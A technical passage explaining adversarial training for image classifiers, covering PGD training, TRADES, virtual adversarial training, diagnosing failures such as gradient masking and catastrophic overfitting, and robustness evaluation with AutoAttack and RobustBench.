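Mądry and colleagues dropped the clean images and trained only on PGD examples. On CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of 2/255 with ε = 8/255, and compared an ordinary residual network with one whose layers were ten times as wide:

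| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Standard | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Standard | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

PGD training raised the wide network's accuracy under the 20-step attack from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered its clean accuracy by 7.9 points. Mądry and colleagues called this robustness significant but still far from satisfactory. Attacks were less effective when they used a substitute network's gradients. Under the seven-step attack, the PGD-trained network's accuracy was 64.2% with gradients from a separately trained copy and 86.0% with gradients from a network with standard training.

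MNIST was much easier. A small convolutional network trained with 40 steps of PGD and ε = 0.3 had 98.8% accuracy on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest attack, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts.

Widening the CIFAR-10 network raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points with PGD training and by 2.5 points with standard training. A robust classifier has to give the same answer throughout the box of allowed perturbations around each image. A straight boundary that separates two sets of points may still cut through many of the boxes around them, so the network needs a more complicated boundary and more capacity to represent it.

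To test this, Mądry and colleagues trained a series of MNIST networks, each twice the size of the last. The smallest had two filters in its first convolutional layer, four in its second and a hidden layer of 64 units. Small networks could learn to classify digits with standard training, but under PGD training they collapsed to giving the same answer for every image. A constant answer is robust because no perturbation can change it. A network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 has a loss of ln 10, or 2.30, under any attack. If a small network cannot find a decision boundary with a lower worst-case loss, the min-max objective favours the constant answer. Larger networks fitted the adversarial examples better, and their worst-case loss was lower.

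### TRADES and the trade-off weight

Developers who train only on perturbed images can't directly control how much clean accuracy they give up. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) addressed this by splitting the robust error into two parts. The natural error is the share of unperturbed inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, so an attacker can push them across.

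Their method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

minimise the average of L(f(x), y) + (1/λ)·max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)),

where f(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network assigns to x, and x′ is any image within ε of x. The first term is the ordinary label loss on the clean image. The second compares the network's prediction for the perturbed image with its prediction for the clean image, not with the label, and so pushes the decision boundary away from the data. The weight 1/λ, which later papers usually call β, sets the balance between them.

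Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict with inputs between 0 and 1 whose true label switches at every interval of length ε. A classifier that follows these labels makes no errors on clean inputs, but every input is within ε of a switch, so an attacker can make it fail every time. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong half the time, and no attack can raise its error rate. The objective favours the accurate classifier as 1/λ approaches zero and the constant one as 1/λ grows.

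For two classes, they proved that a loss of this form bounds how far the robust error exceeds the lowest possible natural error, and that the bound is tight in the worst case. The version for many classes is a heuristic extension of that result. TRADES also needs a small change to PGD, because at x′ = x the two predictions are identical and the second term is at its minimum, where its gradient is zero. It therefore adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 before the first step.

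The effect of the weight is visible in their tests of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.031 and a 20-step PGD attack:

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Most of the gain in robustness comes before the weight reaches 3. Raising it from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points and increases robust accuracy by only 1.0 point.

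Using TRADES with a weight of 6 on a larger network, Zhang and colleagues reported 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the earlier model of Mądry and colleagues. Much of that gap has since disappeared. *ExGrad* (2026) trained a network of the same design with ordinary PGD training and measured 85.7% clean accuracy and 55.2% under 20 steps. In Cevher's comparison of the best checkpoints on CIFAR-10, TRADES was slightly ahead under ten steps of PGD (47.9% against 46.7%) but slightly behind under Auto-PGD (43.3% against 44.4%). TRADES has a clearer advantage in its adjustable weight.

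### Virtual adversarial training

The second term of TRADES does not contain the label, so unlabelled images can help estimate that term. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) had already based a training method on such a term. While FGSM searches for the perturbation that most lowers the probability of the correct label, virtual adversarial training searches for the one that most changes the network's prediction, regardless of the correct label.

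Suppose the network gives an unlabelled digit a probability of 0.7 for "4" and 0.3 for "9". The method searches for the small perturbation that moves these probabilities furthest, then trains the network to give the perturbed digit 0.7 and 0.3 again. The current prediction acts as a "virtual" label. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, define the perturbation as

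r = the vector with ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε that maximises D[p(x), p(x + r)],

where p(x) is the predicted distribution over labels and D is a divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the distributions are equal. The full training loss is the label loss on the labelled images plus α times the average divergence over all images, labelled and unlabelled. During the weight update, p(x) stays fixed as the target, and only the prediction for the perturbed image changes.

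As in TRADES, the gradient of the divergence is zero at r = 0, so a single FGSM-style step from the original image has no direction to follow. Miyato and colleagues used the curvature instead. Close to r = 0, the divergence is approximately ½·rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of its second derivatives. It grows fastest along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue. The power method finds this direction by starting from a random vector, multiplying it by H, rescaling it to length one and repeating. The program doesn't need to build H, because the gradient a tiny distance along the vector is almost proportional to H times the vector. Finally, the method scales the direction to length ε.

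One round of the power method is usually enough, and Miyato and colleagues say the method takes no more than three times as much computation as standard training. The developer has to choose only ε and α, and the researchers left α at 1 in all their experiments. The target can be wrong. If the network confidently misclassifies an unlabelled 4 as a 9, the method will make that error more stable. Miyato and colleagues expected the predictions to be close to the truth when there are many labelled images.

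The method was designed to improve accuracy when few labels are available, not to defend against an attacker. With an extra term that favours confident predictions, it gave the best results of its time on partly labelled versions of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. These results measure accuracy on clean images, so they do not show how well the networks would withstand PGD.

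### A current recipe

In 2026, researchers still train robust CIFAR-10 classifiers in much the same way as Mądry and colleagues did. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses ε = 8/255 and ten PGD steps of 2/255. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) and *ExGrad* use the same values, as do all four defences tested in *SDM* (2026). Ten such steps can move a pixel by 20/255, enough to cross the full allowed range of 16/255, whereas the original seven steps could cover only 14/255.

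The other settings vary little between these papers:

| Setting | Usual value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Cross-entropy on perturbed images, or TRADES with a weight of about 6 | TRADES allows control over the balance with clean accuracy |
| Optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent with momentum 0.9 | Momentum smooths out differences between batches |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | Limits the size of the weights |
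| Learning rate | 0.1, divided by 10 twice in the last quarter of 100 epochs | Large updates make fast progress, and small ones let the weights settle |
| Batch size | 128 | Suits a dataset of 50,000 images and a single graphics card |
| Augmentation | Random crops and horizontal flips | Adds variety without changing the label |

In the training curves of Mądry and colleagues, the adversarial loss on CIFAR-10 drops sharply each time the learning rate goes down.

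The last epoch often doesn't produce the most robust network. In Cevher's comparison, a PGD-trained network had 46.7% accuracy under ten steps of PGD at its best checkpoint and 39.9% at the end of training. A developer should therefore attack separate validation images after every epoch and keep the weights with the highest robust accuracy, much as Goodfellow and colleagues did on MNIST. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) uses ten steps of PGD for this check. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) reports both the best and the final epoch, so readers can see how stable the training was.

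Averaging the weights over time is another improvement that takes little compute. The program keeps a second copy of the network and, after each update, moves it a small fraction of the way towards the current weights. The copy changes more smoothly than the network in training, and the developer uses it for testing. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, the best of the training methods that use less compute reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Only multi-step PGD training with weight averaging did better, and it used several times as much compute.

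A developer can check an implementation against the PGD baselines in *ExGrad*. WideResNet-28-4 had 83.0% clean accuracy and 49.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the larger WideResNet-34-10 had 85.7% and 51.8%. A much higher robust accuracy from the same recipe and data would be a reason to suspect a weak attack or a bug.

The strongest models keep the same attack but change most of the other training choices. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack with a far larger network and 300 million synthetic training images. They too used ten steps of 2/255, with a TRADES weight of 5. At each update, their averaged copy of the weights moved 0.5% of the way toward the current weights. They also used label smoothing of 0.1, which discourages extreme confidence by spreading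 a tenth of the target probability over all the classes. They replaced ReLU with SiLU, a smooth activation function. After a search over settings, they used batches of 2,048 for the larger datasets and lower learning rates for larger datasets, ranging from 0.3 down to 0.1. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed a model from this work as first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers.

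Ten PGD steps often take too much computation for larger photographs. Luo and colleagues trained on the 1.28 million images of ImageNet for 50 epochs with only two steps, as a compromise between computation and stability. *ExGrad* also uses two steps for a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with ε = 4/255, and tests the trained model with ten steps.

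## Recognising and repairing failed adversarial training

The loss on perturbed training images can fall because the network has learned to withstand the perturbations or because the attack has stopped finding harmful ones. The loss alone is not enough to tell which has happened, because the attack computes its perturbations from the same weights that training changes. Training weakens one-step attacks especially easily, and label leaking, gradient masking and catastrophic overfitting arise mainly with them. In robust overfitting, which also affects PGD training, the network does learn to withstand the attack, but much better on its training images than on new ones.

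### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained the image classifier Inception v3 on ImageNet, using FGSM to perturb half of each batch. The trained network classified 76.6% of clean test images correctly, but 88.7% of images that FGSM had perturbed with ε = 8/255, so the perturbations were making the images easier to classify.

FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the pattern it adds depends on that label. For the three-pixel classifier with ε = 0.1, every "positive" image receives (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1) and every "negative" one receives (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). These patterns always move a linear classifier's score towards the wrong label, but a deep network that learned to recognise them could classify the image from the pattern alone.

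Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an image perturbed using the true label but misclassifies the same image perturbed without it. By this definition, Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network leaked 79 of 10,000 labels at ε = 0.3. FGSM caused many more errors than that, so accuracy under attack stayed below clean accuracy and the leak went unnoticed.

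The sign is obvious on ImageNet, where accuracy on FGSM examples rises above accuracy on clean images. The effect disappears under iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to recognise. It also disappears if the attack does not use the true label. Kurakin and colleagues therefore trained a network on single steps towards the class it gave the lowest probability. Its accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% under the same attack at ε = 8/255.

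Another option is to step away from the class the network predicts. Kurakin and colleagues recommend this for testing, but training with it barely improved robustness. At ε = 2/255, a network trained this way had 43.2% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 40.7% with no adversarial training and 72.9% when training used steps towards the least likely class.

However, stopping the leak did not make the network robust. At ε = 16/255, the network trained on least-likely-class steps had 73.9% accuracy under the single-step attack but 1.5% under the iterative version, compared with 0.7% for a network with standard training.

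### Gradient masking

Kurakin and colleagues expected their network at least to resist attackers who could not see its weights, because iterative adversarial examples rarely transferred between networks. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) tested the same network in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* and found that it did not resist such attackers.

One-step training requires a low loss only at the point that the attack reaches. A robust network meets this requirement because its loss is low throughout the perturbation set. A network can also meet it if its loss surface curves so sharply around each image that the gradient there leads to a harmless point. Tramèr and colleagues call this outcome a degenerate minimum. It is a form of gradient masking, in which an attacker can no longer use the local gradient to find where the loss is high.

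They measured the effect on 1,000 test images. Against a standard Inception v3, the one-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found. Against the adversarially trained version it reached only 7%. The gradients had not vanished, since their average norm was larger than in the standard network (0.17 against 0.10), but they had become misleading. Error rates under several attacks with ε = 16/256 show the same problem:

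| Attack | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step of ε/2, then a gradient step of ε/2 | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| One gradient step computed on another network, Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |

Two of these comparisons reveal masking. An attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who uses another network's gradient, but the other network's gradient caused more errors on the adversarially trained network than its own gradient did. A random first step also caused more errors on that network than a first step along the gradient, so the local gradient was worse than a random direction for finding adversarial examples.

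Perturbations computed on the masked network were also less effective against other networks. They gave Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for perturbations computed on the standard Inception v3. Training had therefore weakened the attack itself, as well as making the network resistant to it.

Tramèr and colleagues' remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the perturbations from other networks whose weights stay fixed, so the network in training cannot weaken them. For each batch, the program picks either the current network or one of the fixed ones as the source. With two fixed networks, the worst error rate over 20 transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to 34.0%, while the error rate on clean inputs rose from 22.0% to 23.6%.

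This repair works only against attackers who don't have the network's weights. Under iterative attacks that used the network's own gradients, error rates were about the same as before. Training with PGD addresses the cause more directly, because an attack that recomputes its gradient after every step is harder for masking to defeat. Masking can still appear in new defences, and stronger attacks later broke many defences that relied on it.

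### Catastrophic overfitting

A random step made the one-step attack stronger, but adding one during training did not make Tramèr and colleagues' MNIST network robust to PGD. The network had over 90% accuracy under the training attack but 18.0% under 20 steps of PGD.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, succeeded by drawing the starting point uniformly from the whole perturbation set and taking a gradient step of ε instead of ε/2. Over ten runs on MNIST, their version averaged 86.2% robust accuracy, against 34.6% for the earlier one. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, a slightly longer step of 10/255 gave 46.1% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.7% for seven-step PGD training on a similar schedule.

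Small changes to these settings made training fail. Either starting from the unperturbed image or using a step of 16/255 reduced PGD accuracy to 0.0%, although clean accuracy stayed at about 85%. Wong and colleagues saw that such networks first became fairly robust, then lost all robustness within an epoch or two. They named this catastrophic overfitting.

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) recorded one such collapse while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM. Around epoch 23 of 30, test accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% under PGD but jumped from 43.5% to 86.7% under FGSM, so a developer who watched only FGSM accuracy would have seen a sudden improvement.

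#### The loss of local linearity

FGSM finds the worst perturbation only if the input gradient keeps roughly the same direction throughout the perturbation set. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this with gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within ε of it. Alignment is 1 when the loss is linear in the pixels and 0 when the two gradients are perpendicular. During the collapse, it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05.

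A network can pass FGSM and fail PGD when its loss rises and then falls along the FGSM direction. Suppose that moving an image a distance a in that direction gives a loss of 0.1 + 800a(0.1 − a), with ε = 0.1. FGSM takes its full step to a = 0.1, where the loss is back at 0.1 and the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.90. PGD with steps of 0.025 stops at a = 0.05, where the slope is zero, the loss is 2.1 and the correct label has a probability of 0.12. Real collapsed networks show a similar pattern. Wong and colleagues found that PGD perturbations against them tend to lie inside the perturbation set, while those against robust networks lie near its edge.

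Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that even a network with one convolutional layer of four filters can collapse. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified fine noise, and its weights had grown much larger than those of the other filters. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

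#### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start prevents the collapse by making the perturbations more varied. Without a random start, FGSM moves every pixel by exactly ε, and the network may learn to resist only changes of that size. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running ten-step PGD training with every pixel's change rounded to +ε or −ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so the lack of variety did not reduce robustness.

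Their own explanation was that a random start shortens the average perturbation in ℓ2 norm, which keeps it where the linear approximation is accurate. FGSM with a shorter step of 7/255 and no random start did about as well as FGSM with a random start (45.4% against 45.6%, both with early stopping).

de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, then found a case that this explanation does not cover. Their method, N-FGSM, makes the training perturbations larger and still avoids the collapse. It adds uniform noise of up to 2ε to each pixel, takes an FGSM step of ε from the noisy image and does not clip the result back to within ε of the original. A pixel can therefore move by as much as 3ε. Lengthening the gradient step without adding noise did not work. With noise of up to ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.7% robust accuracy, and a step of 1.5ε gave zero. Strong noise seems to keep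 the loss surface smooth, but why it does so remains unclear.

#### Remedies

Regular checks during training are the safeguard that takes the least compute. Wong and colleagues ran five steps of PGD on a single training batch at the end of each epoch and stopped training when accuracy suddenly dropped. For FGSM without a random start, this left a network with 38.9% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was 71.1%, 14 points lower than after full training.

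GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed, tries to prevent the collapse by adding a penalty to the FGSM training loss:

λ·(1 − cos(g(x), g(x + η))),

where g is the input gradient, η is random noise within ε and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way. Its weight update has to differentiate a gradient, which makes training about three times as slow as plain FGSM training. The strength also needs tuning. On CIFAR-10, λ rose from 0.2 at ε = 8/255 to 2 at ε = 16/255.

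Their comparison on CIFAR-10 gives average accuracy over five runs, under 50 steps of PGD with ten restarts and without early stopping:

| Training method | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with a random start | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| PGD, two steps | 48.4% | 9.9% |
| PGD, ten steps | 50.0% | 33.2% |

At ε = 16/255, the results for two-step PGD had a standard deviation of 14 points, so a second gradient step does not reliably prevent the collapse. Under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, GradAlign reached 44.5% accuracy, against 42.8% for FGSM with a random start, so it is unlikely that GradAlign merely masks the gradient.

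N-FGSM matches or exceeds GradAlign's robustness with about a third of the training compute. At ε = 10/255 it reached 41.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, where Andriushchenko and Flammarion had measured 0% for FGSM with a random start. Its default noise level worked in nearly all the experiments, but some settings with large ε or a wider network needed more noise or a shorter step. Ten-step PGD training remained more robust, and its lead grew with ε.

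The collapse is less predictable on ImageNet. At ε = 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw FGSM with a random start fall to 0.1% while plain FGSM kept 20.6%. de Jorge and colleagues found the reverse, with 16.5% for the random start and 0.1% for plain FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat their runs with different random seeds because of the computation involved, so neither ordering can be assumed to hold in general.

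Lin's 2025 thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, based partly on papers from 2023 and 2024, traces the start of the collapse to individual training images called abnormal adversarial examples. These are perturbed images for which the step meant to mislead the classifier fails to do so. The image in the calculation above behaves this way, since the full step brings its loss back to where it started. Training on such images bends the decision boundary further, which produces more of them. A penalty that suppresses them prevented the collapse.

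Lin also says that collapsed networks rely on "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which let them withstand the one-step attack without becoming robust. Lin disrupts these shortcuts by perturbing the weights during training.

### Robust overfitting

In standard training, accuracy on test images usually keeps improving, or at least levels off, long after the network fits its training images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training behaves differently. On CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy jumped when the learning rate first dropped, at epoch 100, and peaked soon afterwards. It then declined until the end of training, while the loss on perturbed training images continued to fall. The same thing happened on other datasets:

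| Dataset | ε | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The drop in the learning rate affects when the decline starts but does not seem to be its underlying cause. Smoother schedules produced smoother curves, but these still declined, and from lower peaks. Larger networks were more robust, but their robustness also declined after peaking. Rice and colleagues concluded that neither classical statistics nor newer theories of deep learning fully explain the effect.

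Robust overfitting is also different from catastrophic overfitting. It develops slowly over many epochs, and the network keeps much of its robustness. N-FGSM prevents the sudden collapse of catastrophic overfitting, but de Jorge and colleagues still saw robust overfitting when they trained with it for longer.

#### Early stopping

Choosing a checkpoint with validation images, as the previous section recommended, avoids most of the loss in robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images for this purpose. The checkpoint that did best on these images had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint of the run.

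Early stopping also explains much of TRADES's initial lead over PGD training. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Ordinary PGD training, stopped at its best epoch, reached 56.8%, about the same as the 56.6% originally reported for TRADES.

None of the usual remedies for overfitting did better than early stopping alone. At the end of training, robust accuracy was 51.2% with cutout (hiding a square of each image), 50.9% with mixup (blending pairs of images and their labels) and 44.8% with the best weight decay setting. Adding 500,000 images labelled by a standard classifier helped more. The best checkpoint reached 59.8%, although accuracy varied widely from epoch to epoch. The strongest current models extend this approach by using very large synthetic datasets.

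#### Perturbing and averaging the weights

The drawback of early stopping is that the network stops learning while it could still fit its training images better. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) describes a ResNet-18 that had 84% robust accuracy on training images and 43% on test images after 200 epochs. At its best epoch, accuracy on the training images had been only about 60%.

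As this gap widened, the loss became more sensitive to small changes in the weights. Suppose changing a weight by v raises the loss by 100v² in one network and v² in another. A change of 0.1 then adds 1 to the first network's loss but only 0.01 to the second's. The second network lies in a flatter region, and in these experiments flatter regions went with smaller gaps between training and test robustness.

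Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) steers training towards flat regions by attacking the weights as well as the images. For each batch, the program:

1. computes adversarial examples with PGD as usual
2. changes the weights by a small step in the direction that most raises the batch's average loss
3. computes the weight gradient at these perturbed weights
4. removes the weight perturbation and applies the gradient to the original weights.

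The limit on the weight perturbation is a fixed fraction of each layer's norm. An absolute limit would be arbitrary in a ReLU network, because multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the output unchanged.

*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes most of AWP's benefit to a reduction in robust overfitting. Small weight perturbations also raised the best robust accuracy somewhat, but large ones lowered it, apparently because resisting them used up network capacity. The size of the weight perturbation therefore needs tuning on validation images.

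Weight averaging, described in the previous section, may not protect against a long decline. With the 0.5% update rate of Bartoldson and colleagues, half of the averaged copy's value comes from the last 138 updates, and one epoch of CIFAR-10 has 391 updates at a batch size of 128. If the network declines for dozens of epochs, the averaged copy will too, so the developer still has to choose a checkpoint.

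### Diagnosing a failed run

The ten-step PGD recipe common in 2026 largely avoids label leaking and the gradient masking that one-step training causes, but it still needs protection against robust overfitting. Recipes with one or two steps also need protection against catastrophic overfitting, especially at large ε, and researchers were still publishing new remedies for it in 2026.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
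|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM accuracy is higher than clean accuracy | Label leaking | Repeat the attack without the true label | Step towards the least likely class or a random one, or train with PGD |
| Transferred attacks do more damage than attacks with the network's own gradient | Gradient masking | Add a random first step, and compare one-step and PGD losses | Train with PGD; ensemble adversarial training helps only against transferred attacks |
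| PGD accuracy falls to near zero within an epoch or two while FGSM accuracy jumps | Catastrophic overfitting | Run five PGD steps on one training batch after each epoch | Return to the last good checkpoint, then use N-FGSM, GradAlign or more PGD steps |
| Robust accuracy rises on training images but falls on validation images | Robust overfitting | Run PGD on about 1,000 validation images after each epoch | Keep the best checkpoint, and consider AWP, weight averaging or more data |

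## Testing how robust the trained model is

Even when a training run passes all of these checks, the network's accuracy under PGD is only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy. Computing the exact value is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020, *RobustBench*), so evaluating a claim of robustness requires evaluating the attacks used to test it.

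### Defences that hid their gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers of all nine argued that their methods worked against white-box attackers, but none gave a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, without exceeding the perturbation limits in the original papers.

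In these seven cases, the defence's design spoiled the gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually leaves this row unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction in which to change the pixel. The attackers ran the real encoding in the forward pass but differentiated a smooth approximation of it in the backward pass, a technique they named backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). At ε = 0.031, or about 8/255, it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50% to 0%.

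Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported robust accuracy of 80%. BPDA lowered that to 30%, well below the 47% that adversarial training achieves alone. The network had been trained against a weak attack and did not withstand a stronger one. The original paper contained a warning sign, since adversarial examples transferred from another network lowered accuracy to 67%, further than the white-box attack did.

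Another defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, so a single gradient describes only one random version of the network. An attack that averaged the gradient over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT), reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%. A third defence, PixelDefend, cleaned the image with a long computation through which gradients vanish or explode. BPDA bypassed that computation and reduced accuracy from a reported 46% to 9%.

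Adversarial training was one of the two methods that withstood the attacks. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under attacks of 100 to 10,000 steps, in line with the original claim. The method adds nothing to the network that would hide its gradient, and the training examples already come from an attack that follows that gradient. Mądry and colleagues had also run the usual tests for gradient masking. The other method was a variant of adversarial training with a much lower claimed accuracy, about 15% at ε = 0.015, compared with over 70% for the network of Mądry and colleagues at the same ε.

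### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Athalye and colleagues had to write a new attack for almost every defence. Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run without tuning, so they built AutoAttack from four attacks with fixed settings. The three that use gradients take 100 steps per run. For each attack, the last column shows the largest gap, across 49 models, between its result and that of the strongest of the four on the same model.

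| Attack | How it searches | What it catches | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Raises the ordinary label loss, adjusting its own step size | Robustness that came from a badly chosen step size | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD with the DLR loss | Pushes the image towards each of nine wrong classes in turn | Cross-entropy gradients that round to zero | 12 points |
| FAB | Looks for the closest image on the other side of the decision boundary | Examples that loss-raising attacks miss, including some behind masked gradients | 59 points |
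| Square Attack | Makes up to 5,000 random changes and keeps those that help, using only the network's output scores | Gradients that are masked or missing | 70 points |

The DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) deals with a weakness of cross-entropy. Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of the network's answers, but the second class now has a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰. A computer working in 32-bit numbers rounds this to zero, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes zero as well. The DLR loss is

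−(correct score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

The DLR loss is −2/4 in one case and −200/400 in the other. Both equal −0.5, so rescaling the scores cannot hide the direction of attack. With cross-entropy, the scale of the scores did hide it for one of the CIFAR-10 models. That model's accuracy was 81.3% on clean images and 79.7% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but 41.2% with the DLR loss. Dividing the model's scores by a constant also made ordinary PGD far more effective.

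AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on that image. This matters because different attacks may succeed on different images. If one attack fools the network on half of the images and another fools it on the other half, accuracy is 50% under each attack alone but 0% under the two together.

Using AutoAttack, Croce and Hein measured a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one of the 49 models. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight of them. For the exception, the results differed by 0.03 points, and the original test had used 180 restarts of 200 steps each. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%. The most robust models were all variants of adversarial training. Croce and Hein also tested nine randomised models, averaging 20 gradients at each step. All nine scored below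 their reported accuracy, seven by more than 10 points.

### Attacks fitted to the defence

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. Its four fixed attacks can't cover every design, and developers may, even unintentionally, favour designs that happen to defeat them. Athalye and colleagues therefore also ask for an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. If the developer later changes the defence, the attack has to change too.

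The k-Winners-Take-All defence keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes the gradient unreliable. Its paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, and most of the last part of the drop came from Square Attack, the only component that needs no gradient. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one, which lowered accuracy to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks finish.

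Other attacks may also beat AutoAttack on models that trigger no warning. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, describes an attack by Guo and colleagues that did so on 16 of 20 defences. The attack targets imbalanced gradients, where one part of the loss dominates and steers the attack in a poor direction.

### RobustBench and its current figures

RobustBench ranks models using the AutoAttack suite and accepts only models that the suite can test reliably. A model must have gradients that are generally not zero, always give the same output for the same input, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. Croce and colleagues say that defences which break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without adding much real robustness. The rules may also exclude a good defence, and the researchers plan to relax them if reliable standard tests appear.

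Each entry needs a public paper and a copy of the trained model, which the organisers test themselves. The ℓ∞ limit on perturbations is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. If anyone finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the lower figure appears in a separate column for the best known robust accuracy.

These are some of the CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench as of April 2026:

| Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known robust accuracy |
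|---|---|---|---|
| Largest network of Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable Neural ODE | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| Wide network of Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Standard training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

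The best result is about 30 points higher than the 2017 method's, but below the ceiling of about 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues predict.

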